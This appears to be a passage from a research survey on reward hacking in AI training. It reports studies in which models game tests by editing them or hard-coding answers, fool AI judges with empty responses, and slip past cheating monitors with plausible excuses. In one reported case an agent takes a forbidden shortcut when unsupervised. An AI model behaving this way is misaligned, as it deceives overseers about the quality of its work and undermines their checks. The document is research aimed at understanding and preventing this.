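The KL penalty compares what two policies do in a given situation, but small differences in action can lead to very different situations. *Correlated Proxies*, by Cassidy Laidlaw and two colleagues, gives the example of a simulated system that doses insulin for people with diabetes, using a proxy reward that emphasises the cost of the insulin. The trained policy gives slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy, so their actions stay close, but the patients' glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

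Laidlaw and colleagues start from the idea that designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward under the ordinary behaviour they have in mind. They call a proxy *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that a base policy visits. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and ending up with a lower true reward than the base policy's. This is narrower than the usual meaning, since a coding agent that cheats on a few tests but still achieves a higher true reward than the base policy would not count.

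In a traffic simulation, for example, the true reward is short journey times and the proxy is average speed. When cars behave as human drivers do, higher average speeds come with shorter journeys. But a policy that maximises average speed has its cars block the slip roads, which keeps motorway traffic flowing freely and leaves everyone waiting to join it stuck.

To prevent this, Laidlaw and colleagues penalise the χ² (chi-squared) divergence between the states and actions that the two policies visit. This is the average, over the trained policy's visits, of

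(trained policy's frequency / base policy's frequency) − 1

The χ² penalty grows with the ratio, whereas KL divergence grows only with the ratio's logarithm. The policy from the heavy-tailed example has a KL divergence of 0.15 nats but a χ² divergence of about 100,000.

They prove that, if the trained policy visits only states and actions that the base policy also visits,

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

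with each gain measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Take r = 0.8 and a policy with a χ² divergence of 1. The last term is 0.6, so a proxy gain of 0.8 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25, while a proxy gain of 0.5 guarantees nothing. If r is the cosine of an angle, √(1 − r²) is its sine, so the correlation does much the same work here as θ does in the stopping rule.

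The table gives the median true reward in five environments, with the best penalty weight of each kind. Higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions visited | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
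| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every case, training without a penalty produced a worse policy than the base policy, while training with the χ² penalty produced a better one. The penalty also limited improvement, by amounts that varied widely. In the insulin task, the penalised policy achieved 86% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward, but in the pandemic task it achieved only 11%. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the situations don't depend on earlier actions, so the two ways of measuring distance coincide and only the switch from KL to χ² matters, which brought a small gain. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train the chatbot on its "true" reward, a larger reward model, because they found that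 strong optimisation could hack that as well.

These comparisons used the true reward to pick the best penalty weight, which a developer could not do. The theory would set the weight from r, but r is unknown too. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. This leads to a sharper bound:

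gain in true reward ≥ r × gain in proxy reward − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (gain in proxy reward)²)

The subtraction under the root removes the part of the policy's movement that the proxy accounts for, so only the rest counts against the policy. In the example with r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 0.8, the guaranteed true gain rises from 0.25 to 0.28. Their policies had better worst-case rewards than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method in all five environments tested. But they too had to search for a value of r, and chose values ranging from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin.

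They also found that policies trained with the earlier method still visited some states and actions that the base policy never did. The correlation gives no information about the true reward there, so neither bound applies. This happened because the network that estimates how far the two policies differ had not been trained enough to detect these visits. Training it for longer reduced the problem considerably.

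### Ensembles of reward models

Developers can penalise the policy for producing responses whose reward is uncertain, instead of measuring how far the policy has moved. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes this family of methods. One way to detect uncertainty is to train several reward models and compare their scores. Suppose three models score one response 9, 9 and 3, and another 7, 7 and 6. The first has the higher average, but a policy rewarded with the lowest of the three scores gets a higher reward for the second.

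An ensemble helps only if its reward models make different mistakes. If they all learned from the same comparisons that long answers are better, they will all give padding a high score. In the chatbot experiments by Liu, Sun and Zheng, an ensemble improved only a little on the base policy's true reward, and its worst-case reward was lower than their own method's. Their proxy was a very small model, with 70 million parameters, so ensembles of stronger models may do better. They suggest combining the two approaches by using a more robust reward model as the proxy in their penalty. A proxy that correlates better with the true reward would also need a lighter penalty, so better graders could reduce the benefit lost by limiting optimisation.

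## Does over-optimisation get worse as models grow?

Each way of limiting optimisation has a setting that developers must choose, such as a quantilizer's fraction q or the weight of a KL penalty. A setting that works for today's model may be wrong for a larger one, so developers need to know how over-optimisation changes with scale. "Scale" can mean at least four things: a larger policy, a larger grader, more optimisation against the same grader, or a wider range of possible actions. A company's next model often combines all four, and their effects can oppose each other. For example, a larger grader should make fewer exploitable mistakes, but a larger policy may be better at finding those that remain.

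### The first scaling laws

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of over-optimisation in 2022. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of people. It chose one response from each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold model's score.

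They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. The policy's parameters stay the same, but the selected responses differ from its ordinary ones by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. The other method was reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward R closely followed

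best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

with natural logarithms. Each combination of method and grader has its own α and β. Roughly, α reflects the gain from optimisation, and β reflects the over-optimisation that eventually reverses it.

For best-of-n, the gold reward is R = αd − βd², which peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, at d = α/(2β). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or about 6 nats, where the gold reward is 1.25. Reaching it requires picking the best of about 1,400 responses. At d = 5, or 25 nats, the gold reward is back to its starting level, but that would take about 200 billion responses. With these values, a developer could easily sample enough responses to pass the peak, but sampling enough to lose the whole gain would be impractical.

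For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.7, which is d² = 7.4 nats. If a better grader lowers β to 0.4, the peak moves to 20 nats, so a modest change in β can greatly change how long training remains useful.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

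### Larger graders

With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters, larger proxies led to higher gold scores, and β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. In reinforcement learning, the same α fitted proxies of every size, so larger proxies helped almost entirely by reducing over-optimisation. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

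Later experiments with much larger reward models mostly gave similar results. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The policy tended to raise its score by writing longer answers when trained against the smallest reward model, but the length of its answers was much more stable with the largest.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied graders that are language models and give a verdict in words. A policy wrote pairs of stories, a judge chose the better of each pair, and training made the policy more likely to write stories like the chosen ones. The gold scorer was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes for human-written stories. "Answer-Only" judges gave just a verdict, while "Thinking" judges reasoned first. With a 4-billion-parameter policy,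 the best Answer-Only judge was the largest, which had 14 billion parameters, but the 8-billion Thinking judge did slightly better than the 14-billion one.

A more accurate judge did not always train a better policy. On a fixed set of human-written stories, Thinking judges agreed with the gold scorer more often than Answer-Only judges of the same size. Yet policies trained with Answer-Only judges reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. In a separate test, a 79.2% accurate Thinking judge trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy. A fixed test set doesn't contain the stories a policy learns to write because the judge rates them highly.

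The advantage of Answer-Only judges may partly reflect the gold scorer's biases, because it was also an Answer-Only model from the same family. When Raychev and colleagues used a different model to compare 80 pairs of the resulting stories, it chose the story from the Answer-Only run in only 42.

Giving a grader more data also improves it, but the returns diminish quickly. In the earlier example using the formula from Aouad and colleagues, increasing the number of comparisons M from 300,000 to 3 million raises the ceiling on the gain in true reward only from about 4.2 to 4.7 standard deviations, even if the KL budget is large enough not to matter.

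To test this, they trained graders on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found the highest gold reward that each could produce. With the smallest grader, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, log M explained 99.0%, and M explained only 57.1%. The slow growth is therefore more certain than the exact formula. They selected or reweighted responses that a fixed model had already written. Nobody has yet tested the law by training a policy, which might produce responses unlike any in that sample.

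### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues expected a larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner. They compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. The larger policy gained less from training, but it started from a higher gold score. Perhaps a larger policy improves the responses available for selection without increasing the optimisation pressure on the proxy. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

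*Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) reports the same shrinking benefit over a much wider range of policy sizes. With a fixed 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9 billion to 200 billion parameters. That could mean larger policies exploited the reward model more, or just that they had less to learn from it.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured exploitation more directly. Their grader checked each answer to a medical question against a list of criteria. At regular intervals during training, they took the criteria that the grader newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share that three stronger judges all rejected. With a weak grader, this share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, whether the policy had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. The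 larger policies still gave better answers overall. With a stronger grader and the smallest policy, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, so in these experiments the choice of grader mattered far more than the size of the policy.

In other experiments, larger policies over-optimised less. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues used these algorithms to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Direct alignment algorithms skip the separate reward model and train the policy on comparisons between responses, making the preferred response more probable relative to the other. Summary quality, as judged by GPT-4, still rose and then fell as the policies moved away from their starting point, and Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the curve well. The smallest model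 moved furthest and began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to it. Smaller models also relied more on length as a sign of a summary's quality.

However, a direct alignment algorithm uses one network as both policy and grader, with the change in a response's log probability acting as its reward. A larger policy is therefore also a larger grader, and the advantage of the 6.9-billion-parameter model may come from grading the summaries more accurately. That would fit the evidence on graders but would be weak evidence about the effect of policy size.

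In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that larger policies exploited a crude reward less, and that improving the reward reduced the problem further. Their policies had to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images, and the crude reward strongly favoured refusals. The share of responses that a much larger model classed as reward hacking fell from 42.6% for a policy with 2 billion parameters to 18.3% for one with 32 billion. However, 54.9% of the largest policy's responses were still worse than those of a baseline without reinforcement learning. A reward that also checked the answer's content lowered that figure to 26.4% and the hacking rate to 11.9%.

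Raychev's experiments give a reason to worry about larger policies, which peaked earlier under a Thinking judge with 4 billion parameters. The two smallest policies peaked near the end of roughly 460 training steps, the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. The largest policy still had the highest peak, but a developer who reused a smaller policy's training schedule would have trained it far past that peak. Under an Answer-Only judge of the same size, larger policies did better and did not peak early.

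This seems to conflict with Gao's result, and the difference between counting steps and measuring KL divergence doesn't explain the conflict. Gao's larger policy moved a shorter distance in a given number of steps, so if both policies peaked at the same distance, the larger one took more steps to peak. The experiments also used different graders, training algorithms and tasks. Any of these differences could explain the conflict, but Raychev and colleagues do not identify a cause.

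### Sudden changes

Developers can extrapolate smooth curves from small models to larger ones. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found cases where such extrapolation would have failed. They trained policies on nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game, and varied the size of the networks by factors of 100 to 10,000. In five of the nine cases the true reward fell as the policy became more capable, and in four of those the fall was sudden.

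One of the sudden falls came in the traffic simulation where blocking the slip road raises the average speed but lengthens journeys. Smaller networks let a car join the motorway, which slowed the traffic slightly. Only networks above a certain size learned to stop the car on the slip road. The smaller networks showed no gradual worsening that would have warned of this strategy.

In other cases, larger networks did no worse on the true reward, or did better. One reward for the Atari game encouraged a plane to survive while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks generally flew more skilfully, so they got further and scored more points. The insulin result also depends on the designers' choice of true reward. Larger networks lowered the patient's medical risk but used more insulin, which counted as a failure because the true reward was a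 low cost of treatment.

### More optimisation

Longer training can reveal over-optimisation even with the same models. Among the direct-alignment runs with looser limits on KL divergence, many did best after seeing only a quarter of their data, then got worse. When Mahmoud and colleagues tested their medical policy on a separate benchmark, its score peaked at step 200. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain, while the weak grader's score had kept rising. A developer relying only on that grader would have trained well past the peak.

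More optimisation isn't always harmful. Raychev and colleagues tried five limits on how far a policy could move under an Answer-Only judge, and the loosest limit led to the highest gold rating. Those runs had probably not reached the point where further movement does harm.

One comparison suggests that reinforcement learning can also encourage deliberate exploits. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, a version with additional reinforcement learning, on the same tasks. The exploit rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that calls the comparison suggestive. The comparison holds the base model constant, but it covers only one pair of models and doesn't show how the rate changed during training.

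The amount of optimisation a policy has undergone is hard to measure. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning increased KL divergence far more than best-of-n did for a similar effect. Some changes to a policy increase KL divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward, while a small, well-aimed change can affect both a great deal. A KL limit that is safe for one method may therefore be useless for another. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

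Gao's experiments also help explain why the KL penalty acted like early stopping. At any given KL divergence, the penalty increased the proxy reward but left the gold reward unchanged.

Retraining the grader should help more. Suppose developers divide a total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new grader before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, then

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

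With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 2.7, a single round gives a gold reward of 1.36 and two rounds give 2.30. The formula can't hold for every number of rounds k, because the predicted reward would then grow without limit as k increases. It also assumes that whoever labels the new data can still recognise good responses.

### A wider range of actions

A policy can also become more capable because it has more options. In one of Pan's traffic simulations, the researchers rounded the policy's choice of acceleration. As they made the rounding finer, which gave the policy more accelerations to choose from, the proxy reward stayed roughly the same but the true reward fell. Giving the pandemic policy more accurate information about infections had a similar but smaller effect, and in both cases a developer watching only the proxy reward would have missed the decline.

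Coding agents face a wider range of choices when they write larger programs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests. For programs under 10,000 lines, the pass rate on hidden tests was at most 21 percentage points lower than on visible tests. For programs over 25,000 lines, the gap reached 100 points. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in length, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

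The researchers think the number of ways features can interact grows much faster than the number of visible tests. This resembles Wang and Huang's model, in which each pair of tools gives the grader something else to check. Some gaps come from exploits, such as one agent's 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table, but a gap can also appear when an agent honestly writes features that fail to work together. More capable models had smaller gaps, possibly just because they were better programmers. Extra rounds of search did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps grew.

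*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect worse results from very capable agents in complex environments. It identifies conditions under which pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes provably leads to catastrophe, even though simple or random behaviour would be safe. Under those conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results. As in Gao's curves, an intermediate amount of optimisation is best, but the loss beyond that point can be far greater.

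### Why the findings differ

The experiments on policy size may disagree partly because some shortcuts are easier to find than others. A small model can learn to refuse questions or write longer answers, so a larger one has little advantage in exploiting these shortcuts and may be better at the real task. Blocking a slip road to raise the average speed is harder to discover, and only the larger networks learned it. In the coding environment of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), visible hacking appeared only above a certain model size, and only once models could predict what the evaluator would accept. If this explanation is right, a trend towards less hacking could reverse once models can find a better shortcut.

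A model's size alone does not predict when it will learn to exploit its reward. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers trained eight ready-made models with an exploitable reward, and only two, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, learned to exploit it. After fine-tuning on data that included some hacks, models that at first almost never hacked learned to do so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. A model's earlier training can therefore matter more than its size. Comparisons between companies' released models are even harder to interpret because the models also differ in training and architecture, so *EvalSafetyGap* draws no general conclusion about scale from their hacking rates.

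The gold scorer may also miss some of the damage. In one of Raychev's runs, 94% of the stories that a policy wrote at its peak began with the same line, but the gold scorer still rated them highly. A human reader who wanted variety might have put the peak much earlier.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes a way to compare such trends. For each kind of failure, measure the effort needed to bring a model of size N to a fixed standard of safety, and fit

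effort = a × N^s

If s is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model. Canale registered the analysis plans before examining the results and estimated s at 0.60 for making text classifiers resist attacks. A classifier ten times larger would need about four times as much training compute to reach the same standard. The estimate was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky stated dispositions. For sycophancy it was 0.89, but this estimate is too uncertain to show whether the effort grows more slowly than the model. Canale did not measure s for reward over-optimisation.

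Even a good fit on small models can be misleading if a problem has several parts. Suppose the effort is 100√n + n^1.5, where n is a model's size relative to the smallest one tested. Between n = 1 and n = 10, the total grows roughly as n^0.54, which is slower than model size. But for very large models it grows almost as n^1.5, because the second term becomes much larger than the first. Canale proves that, for any sum of power laws like this one, extrapolating from small models underestimates the effort for larger ones.

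None of the fitted laws for over-optimisation has been tested on a policy that deliberately manipulates its grader and gets better at it as training continues. To see where quality peaked, the researchers also needed a measure that the policy was not training against, such as a gold scorer, a set of hidden tests or a simulator's true reward. Developers of a system that is better at its task than any available judge would have no such measure, and could train past the peak without knowing it.

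## Can a grader be made hard to exploit?

Developers who cannot tell when more training starts to make the policy worse can instead change the grader so that known ways of cheating no longer earn reward. This may remove an error, push the policy towards a different one, or only make errors harder to find. Making errors too hard for the agent to find is enough for sufficient robustness, but strict robustness requires removing all of them.

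### How often models game tests

In June 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its runs on one set of AI research tasks, but in fewer than 1% of its runs on a larger set of software tasks. In many of the research tasks, the model could see the code that would score it.

Such rates depend on someone deciding whether an odd solution was a cheat. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this problem by building coding tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers while a test required it to reject 7. They told the agents to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that looked wrong, so any pass was a cheat. GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks from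 real software projects when one expected value was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On self-contained programming puzzles with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%. These figures measure how readily a model cheats when it has no honest way to pass, not how often it cheats in ordinary work.

More recent models vary widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan, an AI security company, published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the cheating rate across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the seven best places, and several models with publicly available weights were among the worst.

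Capability alone can't explain this spread. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest models available and cheated least, while Google's models ranged from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran cybersecurity tests that require a model to find a hidden string of characters without leaving the task's permitted scope. AISI reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model tried to cheat some of the time, and that the rate did not clearly rise or fall with capability. It infers that training techniques matter a great deal. In 2025, Zhong and colleagues had found that more capable models generally cheated more, but the newer Claude models still cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

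A developer can apparently train a very capable model that seldom games tests, but the spread doesn't show how. A low rate would be a success for the grader if it came from better tests during training or from penalties for cheating that monitors caught, but not if it came from training that changes how a model generalises from the hacks it learns.

### Locking and hiding the tests

Zhong and colleagues also tried several ways to make their tasks harder to exploit. Making the test files read-only stopped agents from editing them without reducing honest performance. This helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. It did not prevent other exploits that GPT-5 and o3 used, such as recognising a particular test and returning the output it required.

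Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, because an agent can't tailor its code to a test it hasn't seen. It also made agents worse at the original tasks, since they seem to use failing tests to find their mistakes, as programmers do. Giving agents feedback and letting them resubmit after a failure raised the average pass rate on ordinary software tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised cheating on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%.

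Some of the largest improvements came from changing the instructions rather than the tests. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the contradictory puzzles with a loosely worded prompt and on 1% with the strictest prompt. On the software projects, a stricter prompt only reduced its rate from 66% to 54%. Letting agents stop and ask for human help worked much better there, reducing GPT-5's rate to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. An agent that can report an impossible task has an alternative to cheating on it, but during training it would learn to report only if that earned at least as much reward as a successful cheat.

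A developer can also hold back some tests to catch solutions that fit only the visible ones. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that, on programming puzzles, held-out tests added very little to what an AI judge could already detect by reading the agents' work. Held-out tests are probably more useful for large programs with many parts that can fail together, like those in SpecBench.

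### AI judges

An AI judge can catch cheating that no test was written to detect, but it can also be fooled. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues studied language models that judge whether an answer matches a known correct one. Many judges accepted responses that contained no answer, such as a single punctuation mark or a stock phrase that introduces a solution. The researchers noticed the problem when a training run collapsed. The model being trained had stopped solving the questions and was producing little except opening phrases, which the judge marked as correct.

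They then retrained a judge on examples that included the opening lines of real solutions, cut off before any substance and labelled as wrong. The retrained judge almost never accepted the empty answers and still agreed closely with a strong model on ordinary ones. But the tests only used variations on the same trick, so they give little evidence of how long the judge would withstand a policy that kept searching for a different one. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and a grader that adapt to each other may settle on shared blind spots instead of eliminating them.

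The same limits apply to judges that look for cheating. Gabor and colleagues found their AI judge highly effective in clear-cut cases. Zhong and colleagues' monitors detected 86–89% of cheats on the puzzles, but only 42–65% on the software projects. In one missed case, the agent kept behaviour that its task was meant to replace, and the monitor accepted its justification that this preserved compatibility with older code.

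The detection rate a monitor needs depends on how hard the task is. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for passing the tests, a cheat always passes, and the developers cancel the reward for any cheat the monitor catches. If the monitor catches half of all cheats, the average reward for cheating is 0.5, which is more than the agent would get from honest work on any task it would solve honestly less than half the time. If the monitor catches 88%, cheating has the higher average reward only on tasks the agent would solve honestly less than 12% of the time. The monitor lowers the average reward for cheating but doesn't make any particular cheat impossible. The detection rate may also fall during training, for example if the agent learns to add a plausible excuse to each cheat.

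A monitor might do better by reading the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, cited in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), gave 13 frontier models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. In 72% of the hacking episodes, the model wrote out a rationale, often presenting the exploit as a legitimate solution. A monitor that relied on such statements would have missed the other 28%. AISI found that models often cheated without reasoning about it, and sometimes considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. When AISI asked them afterwards, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

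It is also hard to know how many cheats a monitor misses. METR (2025) had been using AI monitors without a reliable set of known cases to check them against, so it assembled labelled transcripts of cheating and honest runs. Even such a collection contains only cheats that somebody has recognised.

### Adding more checks to a reward

An obvious way to close a known gap in a reward is to add another check. Yao and colleagues tested this in experiments on questions about images. They took the better of their two earlier rewards, which checked the content of the answer, and added credit for citing visual evidence, to encourage the policies to look at the image. A program awarded this credit by matching keywords, so a policy could earn it by naming suitable objects even without using the image. The table gives the share of responses that a much larger model classed as reward hacking.

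| Policy size (parameters) | Reward that checks the answer | Same reward plus keyword check for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Adding the keyword check made results slightly worse at every policy size, especially on questions where the right decision was unclear. For the smallest policy, the check raised the rate on those questions from 30.6% to 36.7%. In this case, hardening the grader opened a new way to cheat, which caused more errors than the check prevented.

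Yao and colleagues also tested the idea on questions about charts, this time with an AI judge deciding whether the evidence was really in the image. Hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that the reliability of a check matters more than the amount of information it adds. That seems plausible, but the comparison changed the task as well as the checker. In the chart experiment, the same model judged evidence during training and measured hacking afterwards, so the policy may have partly learned to satisfy that judge.

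Combining several learned graders has had similarly partial success. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained image generators against reward models that scored how well a picture matched its description and how much people would like it. The weakest of four reward models predicted people's choices correctly 60% of the time, against 88% for the best. When the researchers optimised only the weakest model, its score rose by 7.3% over 400 steps, while the two human-preference scores fell by 2.8% and 4.4%.

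Their remedy includes an AI agent that watches for the first signs of degraded images, discards the reward model responsible and returns training to an earlier checkpoint. It also gives each prompt its own target, because a target higher than a prompt can achieve pushes the generator to make up the difference with artefacts. In human evaluations, the resulting images won nearly 80% of comparisons. Yet only 17% of them beat the original generator's images on all four scores. Discarding a bad reward model removes its errors from the reward, but the developers need a better judge to identify which model is bad.

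### Leaving the reward as it is

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) examines changes other than fixing the reward. The study converted nine small grid environments from a 2017 safety benchmark into text that language models could read. In some of them, the agent receives an observed reward, while the researchers also record a reward, hidden from the agent, for what they actually want.

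In one environment, the agent is meant to sail a boat round a circuit and earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. GPT-5-mini, with no training on the task, ended up stepping on and off a single arrow. Its hidden reward averaged 12.7, against about 45 for completing laps. A large Qwen model that reasons before acting completed the laps and scored 48.4. In another environment, a short cut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, but the designers want the agent always to avoid it. All four large models preferred the short cut, whether or not the supervisor was there.

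High hidden scores could also be misleading. One environment tests whether an agent will let itself be switched off. The reasoning Qwen model got an excellent score because it mistook the tile that switches it off for an object to collect and walked into it.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. The models began near the bottom on both the observed and hidden rewards. In the boat race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies learned the back-and-forth trick and reached an observed reward of about 22, while their hidden reward ended near 0. With the absent supervisor, the 14-billion-parameter policy reached about 40 on the observed reward and 25 on the hidden one. Its hidden reward had improved considerably, but it still took the short cut. The researchers had to stop the largest runs in these two environments before training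 fully converged.

Çağatan and Zhao tried assigning credit to individual steps, prompting the model to explore, showing it more of its past moves and rewarding more varied output. None of these prevented the exploits. They blame a lack of exploration, because the models are competent enough to find a nearby source of reward immediately and then never try anything else. That explains the boat race, where full laps would have earned more observed reward than the trick. It is less convincing for the absent supervisor, because an agent that explored thoroughly would learn that the short cut goes unpunished when nobody is watching, and would still earn more observed reward by taking it. Only changing the reward could correct that, which would be easy in a small grid, where the designers already know what they want and can compute it.

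### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go is an unusually clean test of repeated hardening because its rules are exact, the winner is always clear, and the best programs have played far above human level for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo, one of the strongest of these programs. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could beat the attacker. Its main strategy led KataGo to form a large circular group of stones and then overlook that the group was about to be captured. A strong amateur later learned the strategy and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help during play.

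KataGo's evaluation of a position resembles a grader's score, and in these positions it was badly wrong. KataGo's excellent performance against ordinary opponents had not revealed this error, because they hardly ever produce such positions.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first, which KataGo's developers had already applied, was to train the program on hand-constructed examples of the attack. The second was to alternate between training an attacker and retraining KataGo against it. The third was to build a program on a different kind of neural network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker trained against the defended program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same circular pattern, so the programs had learned to handle particular examples but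 still had the underlying weakness.

This suggests that strict robustness is hard to achieve, since few tasks are better defined than Go. But each defence forced the attackers to train again, so exploiting the program took more work than before. The attackers could also play against a fixed program for as long as they needed, whereas developers can retrain a grader during training, which gives a policy less time to exploit any one version. However, errors in a grader are harder to notice than errors in a Go program, because a successful exploit of a grader looks like good work, while a lost game reveals an error at once.

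### How costly is costly enough?

A cheat that is hard to find may never affect training, but how rare it needs to be depends on the policy's alternatives. With a reward of 0 or 1 and a KL penalty of τ = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of a response that earns 1, relative to one that earns 0, by about 22,000. If the policy cannot solve a task honestly and one response in 10,000 exploits the grader before training, the exploit makes up about 69% of responses at the optimum. If hardening reduces the exploit's starting rate a hundredfold, to one response in a million, its share at the optimum drops to about 2%.

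Now suppose the policy already solves the task legitimately half the time. Those solutions also earn a reward of 1, so training makes them more likely by the same factor as the exploit, and an exploit that starts at one in 10,000 responses ends up at only about one in 5,000. Modest hardening may therefore be enough on tasks within the policy's ability. It is least adequate on the hardest tasks, where developers most want training to produce something new and may be least able to check the result.

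A more capable policy that found the exploit a hundred times as often would cancel the benefit of hardening the grader, so developers may have to harden it again before training each new model. They may be able to keep doing this for a long time if they notice the exploits.

According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan wants a cheating rate very close to 0%, because agents get many chances to cheat each day. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent with 100 chances has about a 55% probability of cheating at least once.

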